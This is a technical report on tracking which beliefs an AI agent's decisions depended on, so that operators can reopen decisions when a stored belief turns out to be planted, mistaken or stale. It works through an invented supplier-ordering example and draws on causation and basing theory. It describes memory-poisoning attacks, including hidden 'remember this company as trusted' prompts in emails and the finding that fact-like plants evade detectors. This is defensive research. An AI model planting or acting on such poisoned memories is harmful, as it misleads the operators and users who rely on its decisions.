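# Belief-dependency tracking: recording which beliefs an agent's decisions rested on

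## The problem, and an example to follow

Belief-dependency tracking records the beliefs behind each decision an AI agent makes. When one of those beliefs turns out to be false, the agent's operator can find and reopen the decisions that depended on it and let the rest stand. This is needed because agents now carry notes from one session to the next and act on them, so a single bad note may have affected many actions before anyone notices it.

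### How an agent comes to hold a belief

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its own steps toward a goal. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent by four parts: a goal, a generator that works out courses of action while the agent runs, a memory that persists across interactions, and an interface for observing and acting. A language model on its own has no such memory, so the software around it saves text outside the model and puts some of that text back into later prompts. The model's context is everything in the prompt it is given.

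Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation turns the raw material of a session, such as tool outputs and reasoning, into candidate memories. Evolution merges the candidates with what the store already holds, which may mean resolving conflicts or throwing things out. Retrieval selects the memories that the model will see for the task at hand. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's action at time *t* is

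*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*)

where *o*ₜ is what the agent observes, *m*ₜ is the retrieved memory, *Q* is the task and π is the policy, meaning the model together with any reasoning it does before it acts. All of *m*ₜ goes in at once. The formula has no term for which of the retrieved sentences made a difference.

Memory software commonly retrieves by embedding search, which converts each memory into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and fetches the memories closest to the current query. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how this works in mem0, an open-source memory layer. The prompt includes the fetched memories and the new messages, and the model then writes further memories, which may be extracted facts, updates of older facts or summaries. Later prompts include these new memories, so the model soon writes memories based on ones it wrote earlier.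 In one run on LoCoMo, a set of long test conversations, the model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversational turns.

A false record survives in the same way. Suppose an agent reads a false claim on a web page. At the end of the session, it condenses what it has read and saves the claim as a note, and the page drops out of the context. Three weeks later, the agent retrieves the note for a related task, with nothing attached to show that the claim came from a stranger's web page. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where stored entries came from, and agents treat what they retrieve as trusted knowledge.

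### Planted, mistaken and stale beliefs

In this report, a *belief* is any statement that the agent treats as true when it decides, whether it is stored in a memory record, in the context or in the model's weights (the numbers set by training). A *corrupted belief* is one that the agent should not act on because somebody planted it, it was wrong when written, or it is out of date. A *decision* is any plan, tool call, answer or new memory that the agent produces based on its beliefs.

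Security researchers focus mostly on planted beliefs, and they call the practice memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues tested it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same model. They placed false or malicious content in documents, web pages, emails and similar material, then checked whether it reached the agent's long-term memory and affected a later session. On HERMES, which saves notes freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, the content reached memory in 67% of cases on average, and 65% of those successful writes influenced a later session. On OpenClaw, which saves notes and loads memory more sparingly, the figures were 34% and 17%. Multiplying the two rates attack by attack suggests that roughly 43% of attempts on HERMES and about 5% on OpenClaw both reached memory and influenced a later session. The results cover only one model, and some tests handed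 the agent its material directly instead of having it fetch the material with a tool, so the gap between the two designs is more informative than either rate.

Filters on incoming text stop only some attacks. The best off-the-shelf detector in the same study caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable instructions or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, precedents or procedures. A sentence saying that a supplier passed an audit looks like an ordinary fact. Some planted beliefs will therefore get in, and somebody will have to work out afterwards what effect they had.

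People are already trying this outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. They came from 31 real businesses promoting themselves, and most were hidden behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Microsoft does not say how many of the attempts worked. In its illustrative example, a finance chief clicks such a button, the assistant stores the hidden instruction, and weeks later it recommends a cloud vendor because of it. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, lists memory poisoning as a technique. The software-security organisation OWASP includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry,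 attributes the problem to agents that carry untrusted input forward after processing it.

An agent can form mistaken beliefs without being attacked. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studies agents that keep compressing their past work into general lessons. Their performance improved briefly or levelled off, then declined, in some cases to below that of the same agents without memory. In one test, GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles without memory, but its accuracy collapsed as it kept consolidating its notes, even though it had access to the correct solutions at each step. The agents' performance declined partly because they pooled episodes that shared no underlying structure.

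A stale belief was once true but no longer is. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The user hasn't retracted the statement about cycling, but an assistant that now plans a bicycle commute has failed to infer that the injury affects it. On 1,200 questions built from 400 such situations, the best model tested answered 55.2% correctly. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old situation still held.

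How far back an investigation has to go depends on the kind of corruption. A stale belief was sound until some date, so the investigation only has to cover decisions that rested on it after that. A planted or mistaken belief was bad from the start, so the investigation has to cover every decision that rested on it. Whoever planted one record may also have planted others that appear to confirm it.

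### The Northfield order

Take an invented purchasing agent that has to choose between two suppliers, Northfield and Southgate. It holds five beliefs:

- b1: Northfield passed its safety audit.
- b2: Northfield quotes the lowest price.
- b3: Southgate needs nine weeks to deliver.
- b4: The deadline is in six weeks.
- b5: The official registry lists Northfield as certified.

Somebody planted b1, which is false. The other four beliefs are true, and the agent got b5 from the registry independently of b1. The agent makes three decisions, each with all five beliefs in its context.

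| Decision | What it needs | Once b1 is gone |
|---|---|---|
| D1: order from Northfield | b2, and either b1 or b5 to show that Northfield is approved | Stands on b2 and b5 |
| D2: turn down Southgate | b3 and b4 | Stands |
| D3: skip the inspection of Northfield's first delivery | b1 | Falls |

An operator who learns that b1 is false should therefore reinstate the inspection and leave the other two decisions alone. (If Northfield itself turned out to have planted the record, a buyer might well cancel the order too, but that would be a new decision on new evidence.)

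The three decisions relate to b1 in different ways. All three had *exposure* to it, meaning that the belief was available to the agent when it decided. *Reliance* means that the belief also entered the reasoning that produced the decision. D3 relied on b1, D2 did not, and D1 may have, if the agent counted the audit among its reasons for approving Northfield. *Steering* means that the decision would have been different had the belief been absent or correct. b1 steered only D3. It did not steer D1, because the registry entry would still have led the agent to place the order. D1 has *independent support*, meaning grounds that remain sufficient after the corrupted belief and everything derived from it are removed. It is also a case of *overdetermination*, in which a decision has several sufficient grounds and removing any one of them changes nothing. Here, b2 together with either b1 or b5 would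 have been enough.

### Why the log does not settle it

An ordinary log, where most operators would begin, records the model's inputs and outputs, with times and tool calls, but not which beliefs a decision rested on. In the Northfield case, the input to every decision contains the same five sentences, so an investigator who searches the log for b1 finds it before all three outputs: an order, a rejection and a waived inspection. Timing doesn't help either, since D2 came after b1 arrived but did not depend on it. Foster makes the same point about agent failures in general, arguing that the investigator has to reconstruct a partial order of causes, in which an action may depend on a conclusion remembered from long before and on nothing that happened in between.

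Checking whether the outcome was good does not fill the gap. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a correct answer does not show how memory shaped the decision. It also separates what influenced an action from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting it, as happened with D3.

The investigator lacks *dependency edges*, which are recorded links from a belief or an earlier step to whatever the agent derived from it. Together, the beliefs, steps, decisions and edges form a *dependency graph*. The quality of the record can be measured by *edge recall*, the share of true dependencies that it contains, and *edge precision*, the share of recorded dependencies that are true. Suppose that D1 drew on both the audit and the registry entry. There are then six true dependencies: three for D1, two for D2 and one for D3. A tracker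 that treated the log as a dependency record, linking every decision to every belief in view, would record fifteen. Its recall would be 100% and its precision 40%, and a search from b1 would return every decision the agent had made. An investigator could instead use *replay*, which means rerunning a past decision with a belief removed or changed to see whether the outcome changes.

### Why deleting b1 is not enough

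Deleting the false record stops the agent from retrieving b1, but it does not put the inspection back on the calendar or change anything the agent wrote while b1 was in its memory. Suppose that after D3 the agent had saved a note saying that deliveries from Northfield need no inspection. A search for b1 would miss the note because it does not mention the audit, and the agent would still follow it for the second and third deliveries.

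Privacy experiments show that such leftovers are hard to remove. These experiments test whether deleted information can still be extracted from an agent, not whether it changes a decision, but the copying is the same. Ameur and colleagues describe a user who tells an assistant a new door code. The assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, and a week later derives a profile entry from the summary. Deleting the user's message leaves all three in place. In their largest test, an attacker could still recover 67 of 71 secrets from the model's derived memories when only the original messages had been made unreadable.

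*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret before its source record was deleted with matched agents that had never seen it. When asked a single direct question, the exposed agents revealed the secret in about two thirds of cases, and the others never did. The summaries in that experiment repeated the source text word for word, which made the secret likely to survive deletion. But when only the separate components of the secret remained, with a public rule for combining them, three different models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that, for summaries, deleting the raw record alone was statistically indistinguishable from deleting nothing.

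In both studies, recovery fell to zero once the experimenters removed or rebuilt the derived copies along with the source. Saleh and colleagues could do this because their benchmark kept a complete record of which summary came from which source. Working systems may have no such record. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes deletion as a cascade through logs, summaries, cached prompts and learned skills. It points out that a system that summarises lossily has already destroyed the lineage the cascade would have to follow.

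Decisions come later in the same chain of dependence. *PACMI* (2026) tests memory systems on cases where one memory supports a second and a third item uses the second, so new evidence against the first can undo a conclusion two steps away. Foster notes that forgotten information may already have influenced an agent's current plans and commitments. By then, fixing the problem may require action outside the memory store, such as phoning the inspector.

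### An idea from circuit analysis

The idea of recording reasons alongside conclusions is about fifty years old. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1977) describes EL, a program that analysed electronic circuits by applying rules to known facts. EL attached a justification to each deduction, naming the rule and the earlier facts it had used. Users could read these justifications to see how EL had reached a result. When a line of analysis failed, EL also used them to trace the failure back to the assumptions behind it, and so avoided searching through combinations that could not work. Stallman and Sussman called this dependency-directed backtracking. The simpler method of undoing the most recent guess first wastes effort whenever that guess had nothing to do with the failure.

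Jon Doyle turned the bookkeeping into a component that other reasoning programs could use, the truth maintenance system. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977), he explains that recorded justifications let a program update its beliefs step by step when it retracts a hypothesis, and identify the assumptions behind any particular belief. *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) gives a fuller account. In the Northfield case, such a system would record two justifications for the conclusion that Northfield is approved, one from b1 and one from b5. If b1 were retracted, the system would keep the conclusion because the justification from b5 would still be valid. The waiver of the inspection would lapse because its only justification would be gone.

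EL needed no extra work to get its justifications, because every deduction applied an explicit rule to listed facts. A language model reads all five beliefs together and produces "skip the inspection" without applying any such rule or listing its premises. Doyle's method can still be used to work out what follows from losing b1, but only after someone has established that D3 depended on b1 and that D2 did not.

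## Deciding what counts as depending on a belief

To apply Doyle's method to b1, an operator needs a definition of "depended on b1". Exposure, reliance and steering are all candidates, but they need to be defined more precisely. Let *S* be the set of beliefs available to the agent when it decides, and *D*(*S*) the decision it makes with them.

*Exposure* to b1 means that b1 was in *S*. A record that sat in the memory store but never reached the prompt does not count. Exposure depends only on the agent's input, so an ordinary log is enough to establish it.

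*Reliance* on b1 means that a chain of steps led from b1 to the decision, each drawing on the one before it. Because this concerns how the agent actually reached the decision, it can be true even if the agent doesn't mention b1 when explaining itself, or could have reached the same decision another way.

*Steering* concerns what the agent would have done otherwise. b1 steered the decision if *D*(*S*) differs from *D*(*S* without b1), or from *D*(*S* with the truth in place of b1). In both comparisons, anything the agent derived from b1 must also be removed, since a leftover note could reintroduce the same content.

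On these definitions D2 still involves only exposure to b1, and D3 involves all three. D1 takes more work.

### Deleting the audit or correcting it

Suppose the agent approves suppliers by looking for an audit first, and checks the registry only if it finds none. It finds b1, approves Northfield and never consults b5, so it has relied on b1. If b1 had been missing, the agent would have checked the registry, found b5 and placed the same order. But if its memory had held the truth, "Northfield failed its audit", it might well have refused to order despite the certificate. So b1 did not steer D1 if we compare what happened with the case where b1 is missing, but it probably did if we compare with the case where b1 is corrected.

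The absence comparison shows whether the record's presence changed the decision, which matters to an investigator looking into whoever added it. Correction shows whether the agent would have acted differently had it known the facts. Because correction supplies information the agent never had, it can give a positive result even for a decision that ignored b1. For example, an agent that approved Northfield from the registry alone, without reading the audit, would also have stopped on learning that Northfield had failed an audit.

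English judges have argued over the same two comparisons in cases about misleading statements. In *The Not-So-Elusive Representation*, a judge's talk to lawyers, Henshaw (2026) reviews a line of decisions that refused to treat the "counterfactual of truth" (what the claimant would have done if told the truth) as proof of reliance. In one of them, a San Marino bank bought complex notes from Barclays. Barclays said that the notes had a AAA rating, and the buyer assumed for itself that this meant very little risk. The buyer would no doubt have stayed away if it had known what it alleged to be the truth, but it had not relied on any statement by Barclays about the risk. Counsel in a later case argued that the test cannot distinguish a mistake that the statement caused from one that the buyer had already made, and Henshaw agrees.

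A lot of money can depend on which comparison is used. In *Nigel Mather & Anor v Balvinder Singh Rattan* (Snowden, 2025), the appeal was brought by Rattan, a company director who had told a couple that a friend they trusted had joined the board. The statement was false, and the couple invested £1 million. Rattan argued from correction: the friend was already acting as a director, so the couple would have invested even if they had known that he had not been formally appointed. The trial judge had asked about absence, and the husband replied that they probably would not have invested without the statement. Snowden rejected Rattan's argument, partly because nothing in the husband's evidence suggested that the couple would have accepted less than a formal appointment.

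The trial judge in that case also dismissed a comparison with what would have happened had the statement been true. That comparison doesn't help in tracking an agent, because if Northfield really had passed its audit, the agent would have held the same five beliefs and made the same decisions, and only the results might have differed. Correction therefore means changing the agent's belief while keeping the facts about Northfield the same.

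The result also depends on which truth replaces b1. That belief may be false because Northfield failed its audit or because nobody ever audited it, and an agent that knew there had been no audit might have been content with the registry. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer includes such alternatives in causal claims, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. A full claim has the form "*c* rather than *c*\* caused *e* rather than *e*\*". Suppose Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed caused her illness, but stealing it rather than buying it did not. Similarly, holding b1 rather than a record of failure made a difference to the order, but holding b1 rather than no audit record did not.

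When a belief is stale, it is usually more useful to test the decision by correcting the belief than by removing it. Suppose Southgate has cut its delivery time from nine weeks to four, so b3 is out of date. Without b3, the agent has no delivery time for Southgate and may still turn it down out of caution. With the new figure, Southgate can meet the deadline and D2 has to be reopened.

### The reasons for which an agent acts

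Philosophers study reliance in people under the name "basing", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. A person may have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a bad one. Turri notes in *Believing For a Reason* that people also act for reasons, and that we should by default favour one account of believing and acting for reasons. This gives some support for applying the idea to an agent's decisions.

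According to causal theories, a belief rests on a reason if the reason caused it in an appropriate way. Much of the difficulty is in saying which ways are appropriate. Alvin Plantinga imagines seeing Sylvia, getting rattled, dropping a cup of tea and scalding his leg. His belief that Sylvia is there helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't part of his reason for believing that his leg hurts. Something similar could happen to an agent if a very long audit report pushed the delivery deadline out of the prompt. Deleting the report would bring the deadline back and might change the agent's decision, even though the agent never used the report as a reason.

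Kevin McCain handles such indirect causal routes by counting only direct causes as bases. As a result, basing no longer passes along a chain of inferences. If Sally infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*, her belief in *t* is not based on *p*, though McCain replies that it still depends on *p*. A dependency graph can record both relations, with an edge for each direct basis and a path for each indirect dependence.

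Keith Lehrer's 1971 objection to causal theories bears on D1. In his example, a lawyer's client appears to have committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he also committed an eighth. The superstitious lawyer comes to believe him innocent of the eighth because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves this, and recognises that it does. But he so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found that the argument alone could not have convinced him, and only his faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer held that the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If so, and if knowledge requires a good basis, the belief must be based on the argument even though the argument does not cause it. Alvin Goldman disagreed, holding that the lawyer does not know if he believes solely because of the cards. *The Superstitious Lawyer's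 Inference* (2019) reports that the case has divided epistemologists ever since.

An operator can avoid taking sides by recording reliance and independent support separately for D1. The agent relied on b1, which led it to place the order, as the cards led the lawyer to his belief. It also had independent support from b5, which was enough to justify the order without b1. Lehrer's case is hard mainly because "based on" has to cover both relations. The parallel with D1 is imperfect, since b5 would have led the agent to place the order if b1 had been missing, whereas the argument alone could not have convinced the lawyer.

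Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer case with a counterfactual theory that allows three kinds of basis for a belief. The first is an ordinary cause. The second is a genuine overdeterminant, like the central leg or the four corner legs of a table that could stand on either. The third, which he called a pseudo-overdeterminant, is a reason that did not cause the belief but would have caused it if the actual causes had been missing and the person had still held the belief. On this theory, D1 rests on b5 as well as b1, although the agent never looked at b5.

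Joseph Tolliver objected that the theory counts too many beliefs as bases. Suppose a student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. If she had held both beliefs without the measurement, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore has to count the first as a basis for the second, although she reasoned in the opposite direction. The same problem arises with D2. If the agent had turned down Southgate without knowing either the delivery time or the deadline, it would probably have done so because Northfield was cheaper and had passed its audit, which arguably makes b1 a basis for D2. A defender of the theory could forbid any extra reasoning in the imagined case, but using b5 would also have taken an extra step, so b5 would no longer count as a basis for D1.

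Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes two further options. On the dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise the belief on losing the reason. This is close to steering by absence, and D1 does not rest on b1 by that standard. On the doxastic account, it depends on whether the reason seems good to the person. The usual objection is that people can act on reasons they are unaware of. The Privy Council took a similar view in late 2025, in a case against Credit Suisse's Bermudian life insurer. Several English judges had required a claimant to have been consciously aware of the misleading statement, but the Privy Council held that it was enough for the statement to have had a causative effect. Henshaw gives the example of a waiter who serves customers on the assumption that they will pay, whether or not he thinks about payment. An agent's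 decision can likewise rely on a belief that its explanation leaves out.

### Causes that the decision could have done without

Lawyers commonly test for causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, starts from this test and shows where it fails. In one case, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it. The forest would still have burned without the lightning or without the match, so the test counts neither as a cause. In another case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. The test doesn't count her throw as a cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

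Philosophers call the bottle a case of preemption, in which one process causes an effect and stops another that would have caused it. D1 has this structure because finding the audit stopped the agent from going on to the registry. If the agent had cited both the audit and the registry entry, D1 would resemble the forest fire.

David Lewis handled preemption by looking for a chain in which each event depends on the one before. For example, the agent might read b1, write "Northfield approved" and move on to prices. That note depends on b1 only if the registry could not have led the agent to write the same line, so it helps to write "approved on audit" instead. The order then depends on the note, provided that the agent would not go back and check the registry. Lewis's method works when the backup never starts, but not for Billy's rock, which is already in the air. Some philosophers also doubt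 that the first event in such a chain always causes the last. A forged warning about Northfield might make the agent look up the registry, where the entry reassures it enough to order. The warning is part of the chain leading to the order, but it counted against ordering, and the agent might have placed the same order without it.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, take another approach. They describe a situation by variables and by equations stating how each variable gets its value from the others. To ask what would have happened, one sets a variable by hand, discards its own equation and recalculates the rest. For D1, let *A*, *R* and *P* equal 1 if the agent holds the audit belief b1, the registry belief b5 and the price belief b2. Let *U* and *V* equal 1 if it reasons from the audit and from the registry, and let *O* equal 1 if it places the order. Then:

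- *U* = *A*
- *V* = *R* and not *U*
- *O* = *P* and (*U* or *V*)

In the actual case *A*, *R* and *P* are all 1, so *U* is 1, *V* is 0 and *O* is 1. In Halpern's modified version of the definition, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome would have failed to occur if those facts had been different while some chosen set of other variables, possibly none, stayed at the values they actually had.
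3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Setting *A* to 0 makes *U* 0, but *V* then becomes 1 and the agent still orders, so b1 fails the but-for test. If *V* is held at 0, its actual value because the agent did not reason from the registry, then setting *A* to 0 prevents the order, so b1 was a cause of it. Setting *R* to 0 changes nothing, whichever variables stay fixed, because the agent was already reasoning from the audit, so b5 was not a cause. A test of reliance should give both of these results.

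Earlier versions of the definition also allowed variables to be set to values they did not actually have, such as supposing that Billy never threw. They needed an extra condition to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause, and that condition had to be revised after further counterexamples. One counterexample that the revision did not fix is an election won by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate who gets no votes is added, the two losing voters count as causes of the winner's victory, which they do not under the modified definition.

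A harder problem is bogus prevention. A bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. Under the earlier versions of the definition, the antidote caused the survival because it would have mattered had there been poison. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) treats the lack of a distinction between normal and abnormal circumstances as a serious defect and adds a theory of defaults to fix it. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison, and normality can rule out even that. Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer doubt that anyone can define "normal" well enough to settle such cases, and instead blame models that leave out too much of the situation.

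The choice of model matters in D1. Without *U* and *V*, the order requires only *P* and either *A* or *R*, and the situation looks like the forest fire. b1 and b5 are then a cause only jointly, and b1 alone is just part of one. Halpern and Pearl regard this sensitivity as a virtue because it shifts the argument to which model best represents the case. In practice, if a tracker does not record which ground the agent actually used, the definition cannot distinguish b1 from b5.

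We can represent the correction of a belief as another value of its variable. So far *A* has had only two values, for the audit belief being present or absent. If we add a third value, "failed", which overrides the registry, then changing *A* to that value cancels the order even when no other variable is held fixed. b1 is now a cause of D1 even by the but-for test, because that test requires only that some alternative value would have changed the outcome.

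Halpern says that one can show at most that a definition is useful, and he does not claim to have proved his right. Applying it can also be slow, because deciding whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. This is still easier than under the earlier versions, and with five beliefs it takes very little computation.

A language model can also make different decisions on different runs of the same prompt. Lewis's definition for chancy events adapts well to this problem. Under it, an event depends on a cause if the event's chance would have been much lower without that cause. So b1 steered D3 if removing b1 would have made the waiver much less likely, which a single replay cannot establish. But a belief can raise the chance of a decision without causing it, just as Billy's throw made the bottle more likely to break even though it was Suzy's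 rock that broke it.

The table applies each account to b1, assuming that the agent approved Northfield from the audit and never consulted the registry.

| Does the decision depend on b1? | D1: order from Northfield | D2: turn down Southgate | D3: skip the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance, or causal basing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swain's basing | Yes, and on b5 | Arguably | Yes |
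| Dispositional basing | No | No | Yes |
| Doxastic basing | Yes, if the audit seemed a good reason | No | Yes, if the audit seemed a good reason |
| But-for test, b1 absent | No | No | Yes |
| But-for test, b1 corrected to "failed" | Yes, if failure overrides the registry | No | Yes |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl, recording which ground the agent used | Yes | No | Yes |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl, without that record | Only jointly with b5 | No | Yes |

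### Choosing a notion to build on

A builder who wants to block actions before they happen should use reliance, because at that point b1 may only be under suspicion and the truth that would replace it may be unknown. Blocking on reliance would hold back D1 and D3 and let D2 through. If the system has no record of reliance, exposure is a cautious substitute, but it would stop all three decisions. An agent that halts whenever a doubtful sentence is in view would be too slow for routine purchases, though the delay is perhaps acceptable for a payment that nobody can reverse.

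Assigning blame requires a test of actual causation. The registry entry does not excuse whoever planted b1, just as a second fire approaching a house does not excuse the person who lit the one that burned it down. The but-for test is especially weak against an attacker who plants two records. If b5 were also forged and the agent had cited both records, deleting either one alone would leave the order in place, so a test that removes one record at a time would identify neither as a cause. Under the modified definition, the two records are jointly the cause, and an investigator has to remove them together to detect this.

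Blame can also come in degrees. Halpern describes a case in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified definition, although courts would typically want to hold the smaller one partly responsible. Halpern suggests a separate measure of blame that accounts for what each company could have known about the amounts.

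Correction is the best comparison for deciding what to redo, because the agent will decide again knowing the truth. An operator can compute independent support from the dependency graph, but it shows only that the remaining grounds were sufficient without b1, not that they would outweigh a failed audit. D3 needs redoing in any case. D1 also needs redoing if Northfield failed its audit, but if nobody audited Northfield, the registry entry may still be enough to support D1. An operator who knows only that somebody forged b1 can test for absence immediately, but has to find out whether anyone audited Northfield and what they found before testing for correction.

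## Recording dependencies when a decision is made

To hold back D3 because it relied on b1, an operator needs a record that it did. The best time to make that record is when the agent decides, because the software can then log which version of each belief it put in the prompt. A few weeks later some of those beliefs will have changed, and the agent may have merged its notes into a summary.

### What the record for D1 contains

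Suppose again that the agent approved Northfield from the audit and never consulted the registry. It placed the order on 20 March, at step 14 of its run, by calling an ordering tool. A record of that step could look like this:

| From | To | Type of link | Recorded by | Source and time of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1, version 1 | Note: "approved on audit" | Derived from | Agent | Web page, 2 March |
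| Note, version 1 | D1 | Reason for | Agent | Agent's own note, 20 March |
| b2, version 3 | D1 | Reason for | Agent | Price comparison, 19 March |
| b3, version 1 | D1 | In view only | Software | Southgate's email, 12 March |
| b4, version 1 | D1 | In view only | Software | Project plan, 1 March |
| b5, version 1 | D1 | In view only | Software | Official registry, 18 March |

The version numbers show when a decision rests on a belief that has since changed. If Southgate cuts its delivery time, b3 goes from version 1 (nine weeks) to version 2 (four weeks). The memory is then up to date, but D2 still rests on version 1, and a check on whether the memory is current will not detect the problem. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) introduces PlanFence, which stores the exact versions of a plan's inputs with the plan and compares them with the current versions before the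 agent acts. One experiment changed only whether an existing validator, S-Bus, received the input versions of a plan inherited from another agent. S-Bus detected none of 30 conflicts without the versions and all 30 with them. In 30 further runs with five live agents, a requirement changed after the planning step. An agent that checked only whether its memory was current acted on the outdated plan every time, while PlanFence completed all 30 runs correctly.

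A belief's recorded source and time show how to check it again. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) distinguishes rereading archived evidence from making a new observation. Rereading the saved registry page would confirm what the registry showed on 18 March, but only a new query can establish whether Northfield is still certified.

The type of link can determine what happens to the linked item. In *PACMI*, when a record is replaced, a claim it supported is marked "needs verification", while a decision that used the claim is kept only as history. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) adds a link from a belief to any pending action that has it as a precondition. D3 is a pending action until the first delivery arrives, so the operator could see from such a link that there may still be time to call the inspector.

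The "recorded by" column matters because some links are more trustworthy than others. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) grades each dependency link as observed in the trace, declared through added logging, or inferred under an assumption. Wang and colleagues make a similar division in their survey of agent traces and examine how each kind of link can be obtained. Software can observe exposure directly, but establishing steering requires a replay or a similar test. The agent can declare reliance, but Wang and colleagues rate declared links as the weakest because the sources a model names may differ from those it used. More detailed logging does not help with this. For an agent that will be audited, they advise logging at the level of steps and using the remaining resources to make replay possible.

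If the agent had cited both the audit and the registry, the record would also have to show that either one was enough on its own. A plain list of b1, b2 and b5 looks the same whether D1 required all three or could have been made without one of them. Doyle's method of storing a separate justification for each sufficient set of grounds would remove the ambiguity.

### Documents, statements and fields

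A link can connect a decision to a whole document or a single statement, or connect a statement to one field of a tool call. Suppose b1 is in a supplier file along with Northfield's address and phone number. A new phone number will flag both D1 and D3 if they are linked to the file, but neither if they are linked to the sentence about the audit.

*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. Its test memory derives 48 items from a simulated person's emails, calendar and other records. One item is a list of important contacts, defined as people with at least a certain number of recent one-off meetings. Each item has a key, which lists the inputs whose change should cause the memory to derive the item again. One version of the key covered every source the item drew on, such as the whole calendar. It missed at most 0.6% of changed items but marked more than 99% of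 unchanged items as out of date, so the memory was in effect rebuilding everything at every checkpoint.

The narrower key covered only the message threads and similar groups of records that the model had cited. It missed 16.9% of changed items after ordinary revisions to the records, and 32.4% after the person had redefined some of the terms. It caught all 222 changes caused by the redefinitions themselves, because it included the version of each definition. Most misses involved records that came within an item's scope after the model had written it, such as a new meeting with someone not previously on the list. Others involved records that had dropped out of the time window.

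The purchasing agent's b2, "Northfield quotes the lowest price", has the same weakness. It compares all the quotes received, so it becomes false if a third supplier sends a cheaper one, even though none of the quotes the agent cited has changed. The record of such a belief needs to include the query ("all current quotes for this part") as well as the results. This also applies to any belief that something is absent, such as "no complaints on file".

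Links to individual fields are useful when one action combines several choices. Suppose the call that places the order has a field for the supplier and another for the price. If the price came from b2 alone, losing b1 gives no reason to recheck it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong without field-level links. Its repair method keeps a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget if the plan cites one unaffected source, even when that source supports only the destination. Field-level links also help with security, because an ordinary log may show that an agent read a web page and then sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page or from the user.

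Finer links take more storage and more work to check. A reasonable compromise for the purchasing agent would be to link statements to decisions by default and record individual fields only for calls that spend money or are hard to reverse.

### Why "came later" is not a link

Using the order of events to fill gaps in the record would wrongly link D2 to b1. The survey by Wang and colleagues deliberately leaves temporal succession out of its nine types of link and stores order as timestamps instead. The repair method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* keeps links for execution order but ignores them when tracing what a bad memory affected, because later steps may include unrelated valid work.

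Links based on order alone also carry little information. If every step depends on everything before it, the number of steps determines the number of links. Zhao found that when trying to predict which agent runs would fail, a dependency layer inferred from the full history gave no information beyond the size of the run.

Timestamps can still rule links out. A decision made on 20 March cannot have rested on a belief the agent first acquired on 25 March. If neither a recorded link nor the timing settles whether a decision depended on a belief, the record should list the dependence as unknown rather than absent.

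### How Tether records links

Many experiments on repairing an agent's memory start with the dependency links already provided. The benchmark for *PACMI* supplies them as annotations. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) compares an extracted graph with one built from verified annotations, and treats the verified graph as an upper bound because no deployed system would be given such annotations.

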